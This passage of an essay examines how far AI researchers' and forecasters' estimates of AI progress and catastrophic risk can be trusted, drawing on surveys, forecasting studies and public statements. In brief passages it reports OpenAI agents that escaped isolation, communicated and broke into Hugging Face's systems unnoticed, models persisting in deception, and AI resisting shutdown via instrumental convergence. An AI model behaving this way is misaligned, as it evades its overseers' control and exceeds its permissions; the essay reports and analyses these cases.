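These participants were not AI researchers, many of whom work with exponential curves regularly, so the results may not carry over. But at least one informed forecaster, Todd, reports similar mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on an exponential trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as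 big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

Respondents to a METR survey (2026) may show the same habit. They estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. The estimated factor grew by 54% in the first year, but they expected it to grow by only 25% in the second. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But LEAP's experts also forecast a slowdown, in METR's time horizons, and the spring 2026 measurement was already within half an hour of their forecast for the end of the year.

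### Specialism and reputation

Ruth, the hypothetical machine translation researcher, knows exactly where translation systems fail, but she may not have tried an AI system on a mathematical proof for a year. If most researchers are like her, each is up to date on a small part of the field and relies on old impressions for the rest. An international panel of experts described something close to this in the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel concluded that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

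That belief could have had any of the causes discussed here, however. If specialisation mattered much, experts from different fields should make noticeably different forecasts, and on LEAP they mostly don't. A better test would compare researchers who use the newest systems every day with researchers who rarely touch them. (Unfamiliarity with work on AI safety is a separate problem, which affects judgements of risk more than judgements of ability.)

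People who forecast fast progress attract ridicule. Gary Marcus dismissed the *AI 2027* scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, many readers saw his argument as company hype. An academic who sees this might prefer to forecast a later date.

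But AI Impacts publishes ESPAI's answers without names, so respondents risked little by forecasting early dates, and their forecasts for mathematics were still too late. Researchers may also censor themselves out of habit, or come to believe what is respectable to say. Someone could test this by asking the same people twice, once for publication under their names and once anonymously. Until then, even the direction of the effect is hard to know, because a calm forecast may damage a researcher's reputation in circles where most people are frightened of AI.

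### Revising a belief before the evidence arrives

If you expect to revise a belief in a known direction, you should revise it now. If you give an event a 10% chance but are sure that in a year you will give it 15%, you already accept that the evidence supports 15%.

Usually nobody is sure what the evidence will be, so today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose there is a 70% chance that next year's AI systems will impress you, after which you would give the event a 15% probability, and a 30% chance that they will disappoint you, after which you would give it 5%. Your probability today should be 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%.

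This doesn't mean that upward and downward revisions must be equally likely. You can say 10% now and think it 70% likely that you will soon say 12% without contradicting yourself, provided that the other 30% of the time you would drop to about 5%. The fall is less likely than the rise but larger, so the average of your possible future estimates is still about 10%.

The panel of the One Hundred Year Study concluded that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the pace continues, we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much. Forecasters can coherently expect surprises if they don't know which way those surprises will go, but a forecaster who expects AI to do better than the forecast should raise it.

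The principle also applies to opinions taken from others. A reader who defers to AI researchers should care what those researchers would say today, and can try to estimate that from their past statements.

### Correcting the 2042 date

ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2047 in the 2023 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, a shift of five years in a little over a year. If it has kept moving five years earlier every year since December 2024, researchers asked in December 2026 would say about 2032.

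This calculation is fragile. It takes its rate from a single pair of surveys, and other pairs give very different results:

| Rate taken from the change between | Years earlier, per year | Date after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 0.3 | 2041 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 2.4 | 2037 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 5 | 2032 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 2018 |

The last of these dates has already passed. The choice of question matters just as much. The date for full automation of labour moved 18 years earlier between the last two rounds, from 2116 to 2098. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 2062, still thirty years after the corrected date for HLMI, although both dates come from the same survey.

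The calculation also stops at an arbitrary point. Someone who believes that the forecast date will keep moving five years earlier every year should not settle on 2032, because by 2028 the researchers would be naming a year that had already passed. The forecast date would match the current date in autumn 2027, so by the principle of expected revision they should adopt that date now. Few people who make the correction would accept this, which suggests that they don't expect the trend to continue.

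The principle holds for probabilities and averages, but the date by which a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance is a median, and a median can drift predictably even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that present methods will lead to HLMI in 2030, and a 40% chance that they will fail and it will take until 2060. The forecaster's median is 2030. Once it is known whether present methods work, the median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2060. It can only move later, but 2030 is still the correct median today.

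There is better evidence that ESPAI's date should be moved earlier than there is for how far to move it. The date moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, and AI has since beaten many of the experts' forecasts. The RAND review found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had also moved towards earlier dates. It is reasonable to think that ESPAI's respondents would now name a year before 2042. But in spring 2026 LEAP's experts did not expect even odds of AGI until the 2050s, so 2032 is not the consensus among experts.

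### Forecasters who revise often

The AI Futures Project has published several revisions since its *AI 2027* scenario, and these can be used to test whether one revision helps predict the next. However, its milestones differ. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose, while a superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

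| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, superintelligence by early 2028 |
| End of December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

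The first date, from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, belongs to a scenario. Kokotajlo later said that the group's own forecasts were already later than 2027 at the time, so they moved back less in December than the table suggests. Still, The Independent reported that Kokotajlo thought things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In February, according to Observer, the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it expected and put AGI between 2029 and 2032.

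A reader who applied the correction in January 2026 would have seen dates moving later and pushed them later still, but the next revision, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved them earlier. Extrapolating the new trend would also have been wrong. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder had moved about 17 months earlier in three months. At that rate, it would have reached early 2027 by summer 2026 and autumn 2025 by autumn 2026, which would have put it a year in the past. In fact, the group's dates hardly moved in August.

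The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest single reason. By their reading, AI was now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

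One of their methods shows how much now depends on METR's estimate. They ran their existing model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by as much as METR estimated, and found that a superhuman AI researcher typically arrived in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. But the simulated futures they kept were very unlikely under the model, so METR's estimate is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no strong conclusions.

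If forecasters use all their evidence as it arrives, their next revision should be unpredictable, and the AI Futures Project's record seems roughly to fit this pattern. Mowshowitz disagrees, writing in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of November's revisions looked like people making up for earlier failures to update, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. This objection has some merit. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of the acceleration, at least 1.5 times, with its Opus 5.5 model. The AI Futures Project's previous forecast predated this estimate, so some of its November revision could have come in September. But outsiders had a reason to wait, because the estimate came from a company describing its own work.

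On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Such agreement confirms less than it seems to when the experts rely on the same evidence. Mowshowitz described both the AI Futures Project's revision and Paul Christiano's new predictions as reactions to METR's report, so a reader who treats METR, the AI Futures Project and Christiano as three independent sources is counting much of the same evidence three times.

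ESPAI's respondents differ from these forecasters in that few of them follow such evidence from month to month. Their opinions are therefore more likely to lag in a known direction, and correcting for that lag makes more sense. Making the same correction to the forecasts of people who revise every quarter will probably add an error.

### When slow revision is sound

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again within a year. Someone who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and ignored every later update would have had dates close to the group's in November 2026. Evidence about AI is noisy, so a person who responds fully to each new report will often have to undo the change.

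Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. One of his several objections in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI may speed up this research. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else, since that might require data from the outside world. METR's report has no evidence on this point.

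Tadepalli also questioned how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments has grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, according to a model by Greenblatt. Such growth is plausible, because a company whose researchers are becoming more productive would want to give them more computing power for experiments, but Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic.

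The third objection concerns the staff's reports. Tadepalli calculated that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how many of their colleagues they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which implies that the newest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's staff compared their best model with no AI at all, but OpenAI's result still makes a factor of 12 hard to believe.

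In a 2025 METR trial, whose results are quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed at random on some of them. Economics experts had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. The developers instead took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial provides little evidence of what AI can do now. But it shows that experts can also overestimate AI, and that people's impressions of their own speed are poor evidence of whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

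METR also gave reasons for caution. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and METR compared the past year with 2023 to 2025, when progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low for future progress if automating more research speeds it up further. The commentary in *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on one stage of training.

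These objections give little reason to doubt that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster, but they are reasons to be cautious about the cause and about what comes next. Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's findings and thinks the situation is grim, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Caution of this kind is different from opinion lag. A cautious forecaster can know exactly what today's systems do and still doubt that the trend will last. An expert who says that AI can't write a working program or prove a new theorem is mistaken about the present. So asking experts what the best current systems can do is a fairer test for lag than asking when AGI will arrive.

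### Lag about capability and lag about risk

Even if experts were too slow to see what AI could do, that does not by itself show that they are underestimating the danger. That claim needs separate evidence, because the danger also depends on what people and institutions do with capable AI, and on whether it behaves as they intend.

In METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They separately estimated the chance of each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every extreme event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

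The two groups still disagreed about risk when told to assume the same speed of progress, so their disagreement about speed doesn't fully explain the gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. For example, if fast progress doubles everyone's estimates, an expert goes from 20% to 40% and a superforecaster from 0.4% to 0.8%. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world quickly, while the superforecasters pointed to technical and physical obstacles and to people intervening.

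The study is only suggestive, because it had just 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. But it does show how someone could admit a large error about AI capability and barely change their forecast of catastrophe. A superforecaster who expects the obstacles to catastrophe to hold can accept that progress is faster than they predicted and still put the risk below 1%. Other people link the two forecasts more closely. LEAP's median expert, for example, thinks a catastrophe is more likely if progress is rapid.

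## Whether knowledge of AI brings knowledge of its risks

An engineer skilled at diagnosing why an AI system is failing to learn may know little about whether people could control a much more capable one. One explanation for calm among AI researchers is that many have never studied such questions. Some critics think nobody, including safety researchers, can yet study them well enough to put a number on the risk.

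### What AI researchers know about safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between what experts know about AI safety and how worried they are. (P(doom) is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field invited 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most invitees had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that Field belonged to.

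Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final aims. A system told to run a factory and a system told to find new drugs would both have a reason to stop people switching them off, because neither could finish its task once switched off. According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

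People can also hold the idea without being familiar with the term. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to instrumental convergence while knowing at most its name.

Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AI will have no goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. They also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected AI to develop its own drives tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents probably held a mixture of the two views, because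 Field linked two statements if the correlation between the answers was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

According to the abstract, 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the tables). But 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

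The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

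### Whether study causes concern

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Field showed experts disagree partly because they differ in their exposure to safety ideas. But familiarity with safety research would also correlate with worry if the worry came first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

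The make-up of the sample could also explain why 29% of the respondents who knew about instrumental convergence believed that future AI will be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field's average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, but seven could be enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose that 18 people knew the idea, that seven of them were safety researchers who all rejected the statement, and that 41% of the other 11 accepted it, as in the rest of the sample. Then about 4.5 of the 18, or 25%, would accept it. The gap would be bigger than the one Field found, even though knowing the idea would make no difference among ordinary researchers.

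Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. Because the reading took less than five minutes and each text had about 22 readers, this is only slight evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

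Field's results could equally be read as showing that alarm comes from ignorance of how AI works, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A correlation cannot establish either conclusion. A proper test would be to teach safety research to randomly chosen AI researchers for several months, then compare their opinions with those of colleagues who had studied something else. Even if the course made them more worried, we would not know whether what it taught was true, because several months of astrology lessons might also make people believe more of astrology.

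### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when experience gives people judgement worth trusting. Kahneman had studied the errors people make, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accepted the same two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that signs the expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. The expert must also have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

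Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, using signs they could not at first describe. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman's early work assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army did not meet the conditions. He felt able to foresee how well each candidate would do, and this feeling remained as strong as ever after results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Experts' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

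Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 research, among other work, for the point that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Shanteau also defined experts as people whose profession recognises them as having the skills to perform at the highest level. AI researchers can recognise who builds good systems, because they can see the systems work. They have never seen a colleague correctly predict an AI catastrophe, so a reputation for building AI doesn't show who would be good at predicting a catastrophe.

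AI research partly meets the conditions. A researcher who changes how a small model learns may find out within days whether the change helped, and after hundreds of trials may have sound intuitions about training. Nobody gets feedback like this about extinction. However, the conditions concern intuition, and someone without feedback may still reach a sound conclusion by explicit reasoning if others can check the premises.

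### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls experts in one field trespassers when they pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits.

For Ballantyne, experts have enough evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. They can still be wrong, since the evidence may be incomplete or misleading. Some questions also need evidence and skills from several fields. To explain the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe also involves several fields, including machine learning, computer security,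 politics and, if the feared weapon is a virus, biology. Everyone who gives an estimate, including safety researchers, sceptical professors and superforecasters, is therefore partly trespassing, or judging matters outside their own expertise.

Critics have made this objection to both alarmed and calm experts. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) endorses Marcus's complaint that most people inside AI who fear extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. On the other side, the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that frightening scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, when any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Psychology is relevant to that argument but less useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do. The blogger Scott Alexander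 replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker seems to have doubted at every stage since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent.

Ballantyne thinks it is often better to investigate questions in another field than to form opinions about them. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never settles who decides which experts have authority on a question, and overlooks the good that outsiders can do. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers often do have relevant skills and evidence, but also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A non-expert can look for signs of this deference. A machine learning professor who got the biology in a scenario from a virologist deserves more trust than one who made it up.

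### The argument that nobody has special evidence

Bringing together experts from every relevant field would not help if none of them had evidence about the risk itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in their newsletter in 2024. They published it again in September 2026, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their argument runs as follows:

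1. A probability has no authority by itself. If a government restricts people's freedom because of a forecast, it must be able to explain the forecast to them.
2. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, on a theory or on personal judgement.
3. There are no suitable past cases. Animal extinctions and industrial accidents don't show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
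4. There is no suitable theory. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. Nobody can do the same for technology and politics.
5. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, so forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.
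6. A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to believe, because an AI catastrophe is too unlike them, and because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers.
7. Combining many guesses doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting.

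Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

Brier scores barely distinguish between very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance, and one forecaster says so while another says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by about 0.01², or 0.0001, which is easily lost among the much larger scores from ordinary questions. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a forecaster whose only fault was never giving a probability below 1%. They calculated that detecting this fault reliably from Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts.

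Scoring therefore can't distinguish a habit of saying 1% from a habit of saying one in a million. A habit of saying 10%, the median answer in the latest ESPAI, is easier to test. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and none of them happened. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The disasters would have to be smaller than extinction, though, and the forecaster might be worse at judging extinction.

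### What a rough estimate is still good for

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can derive the probability of extinction from past cases or an established theory, but a rough guess can still provide some information.

A reader of the original essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the risk. Their partial answer is that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof. But that principle is about how governments should act, and someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe quite likely.

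Some decisions need only a rough estimate. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, an official doesn't need to know whether the risk is 2% or 17%. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that the policy should be much the same for both numbers. A rough estimate is little use if the decision depends on which number is right, as with a ban justified only above 10%.

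*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think success in predicting when AI will reach milestones is evidence about someone's later forecasts of milestones, but not about their forecasts of extinction.

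Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University accepts that probabilities suit this subject badly, and proposes asking experts how much they don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the other three sides, and the figure of 1/3 doesn't show that you haven't seen half the die. Lohn would therefore ask experts for a probability and also, separately, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to measure something nobody can measure.

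Researchers may also be able to learn from smaller harms. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the worst of these at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The smaller harms may happen often enough to test the forecasts. But small asteroids are informative about large ones because both obey the same physics, and small and large AI disasters may not be alike in this way. For example, a bank fraud committed with a chatbot may provide no evidence about whether people could control a system more intelligent than they are.

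### Dividing the risk into parts

Judging whether anyone has special evidence is easier for one part of the risk at a time. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two writers who have spent much of their careers on predictions of environmental catastrophe, recommends examining the pathways to disaster. The table divides one such pathway into four steps and gives invented probabilities for each from Ruth, the machine translation researcher, and Omar, a more worried colleague. Each figure is the probability of that step if the steps above it have happened.

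| Claim | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI becomes able to overpower humanity | 80% | 80% |
| Aims: some of these systems pursue aims that conflict with human survival | 10% | 60% |
| Oversight: their developers fail to notice and correct this in time | 20% | 70% |
| Response: the rest of society fails to contain them | 10% | 60% |
| All four | 0.16% | 20% |

Ruth and Omar agree about capability, and their other answers each differ by at most a factor of six, but Omar's overall estimate is 126 times Ruth's.

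AI researchers, company staff and evaluators such as METR are the best informed about AI's capabilities. They also get the best feedback, because they can test each new model and compare the results with what they expected. Some people have special evidence because they have used models that the public has never seen. Opponents can also agree on what to look for. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, and that this would not mean it could automate real work.

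The people with relevant knowledge about an AI system's aims are those who study how training shapes a model's behaviour. They can run an experiment and get an answer quickly. Lohn cites evidence that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. However, these experiments test today's models, and a system that could not escape human control may behave differently from one that could.

Security engineers and the people who monitor AI systems know most about oversight. They learn from the failures they discover, but they mistake the failures nobody notices for success. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. If Hugging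 Face hadn't, OpenAI's staff might have gone on believing that the isolation worked.

AI researchers have the least advantage in judging how society would respond. Historians, political scientists, public health officials and emergency planners know more, but they learn from rare events in other fields, such as pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, note that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation for pandemics since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of the recommendations. People with the right knowledge also may not have applied it to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that cybersecurity specialists have the skills to study whether swarms of AI agents could take over the whole internet, but don't seem to find the question worth thinking about.

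Researchers may measure an AI system well and still not know how society will respond to it. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, but researchers don't know how often a real leader would follow that advice.

Dividing the risk like this does not make the total accurate. The four steps leave out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI as a weapon, and a longer list can give a false impression of rigour. One blogger split the risk into 11 claims, gave each a probability and got a total of about 37.5%. This seemed too high, so the blogger adjusted it for biases and missing factors and got 3.38%. The adjustments changed the result elevenfold, so the 3.38% depended at least as much on them as on the 11 estimates. A year later, the blogger raised the estimate in a follow-up titled *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*.

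The division is more useful for deciding whom to believe on which question. Ruth might accept METR's view of what AI systems can do and still have good reason to ignore an AI researcher's opinion on how governments behave in a crisis.

### Why long discussion changed so little

Disagreement about AI risk does not seem to arise only because people have not heard each other's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the XPT, in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring people closer together. In April and May 2023 it convened 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts, some concerned about AI and others sceptical. According to Lohn, the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. They spent many hours on the arguments, and neither group moved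 far towards the other.

These sceptics had encountered the case for concern, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain all scepticism. It may still explain some of the scepticism Field found among AI researchers. The institute had chosen people who already disagreed, and its sceptics may have been unusually hard to persuade.

The two groups started from different precedents. In Lohn's account, the concerned participants were swayed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use.

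Lohn shows that two groups could give estimates as far apart as these even if they agreed on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is. Suppose both give that evidence a weight of 0.0005. The sceptics give the evidence against a catastrophe a weight of 0.4995 and treat the remaining 0.5 as unknown. The concerned group gives the evidence against only 0.0015 and treats the remaining 0.998 as unknown. If each group leaves out the unknown part when it calculates a probability, the sceptics get 0.0005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1%, and the concerned group gets 0.0005 ÷ 0.002 = 25%. The participants never gave separate figures for what they didn't know, so nobody can tell how much of the real gap arose this way.

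Some of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Such sceptics accept that AI could be very dangerous but expect the danger to develop slowly, which might give people time to deal with it.

Learning more about AI may therefore do little to settle the argument, since the two groups could read the same test results and still disagree about how fast societies change or how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. Evidence from outside AI might help more. Historians could collect theoretical arguments that people made about other new technologies before those arguments could be tested, and count how many were right. Choosing the arguments fairly would be hard, because people remember the famous successes and failures and forget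 the rest.

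## How to weigh warnings and reassurances from people with a stake

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI risk may judge the people making them instead. AI companies employ most of the people who have seen the newest systems, and many of those who study catastrophic risk full-time would need other work if everyone stopped worrying about it. A stake like this is a reason to discount what someone says, but by less if they would have said the same thing without it.

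### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

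Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added in the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

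The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano had joined the board of its foundation. When he joined, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, as Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reported. He later told an audience in Toronto that most of them would probably die in an accident caused by AI, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

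Geoffrey Hinton then endorsed the 10% figure in his BBC interview. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* shows that the interviewer had proposed the number, so this was not quite a second estimate. Hinton added that it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. His own figure is 10% to 20%, but DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that it covers the next few decades rather than just one decade.

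Later that month Palisade Research released 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded with current and former employees of AI companies, whom it had found through its own contacts. It admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample, partly because most of those who agreed had something to say. SMARTmania also reported that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, and that only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic. The videos are a good source on why some insiders are afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

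### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that companies seeking enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called the warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, suspects another commercial motive. He told Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* that the arguments are science fiction but help AI companies recruit a certain type of person.

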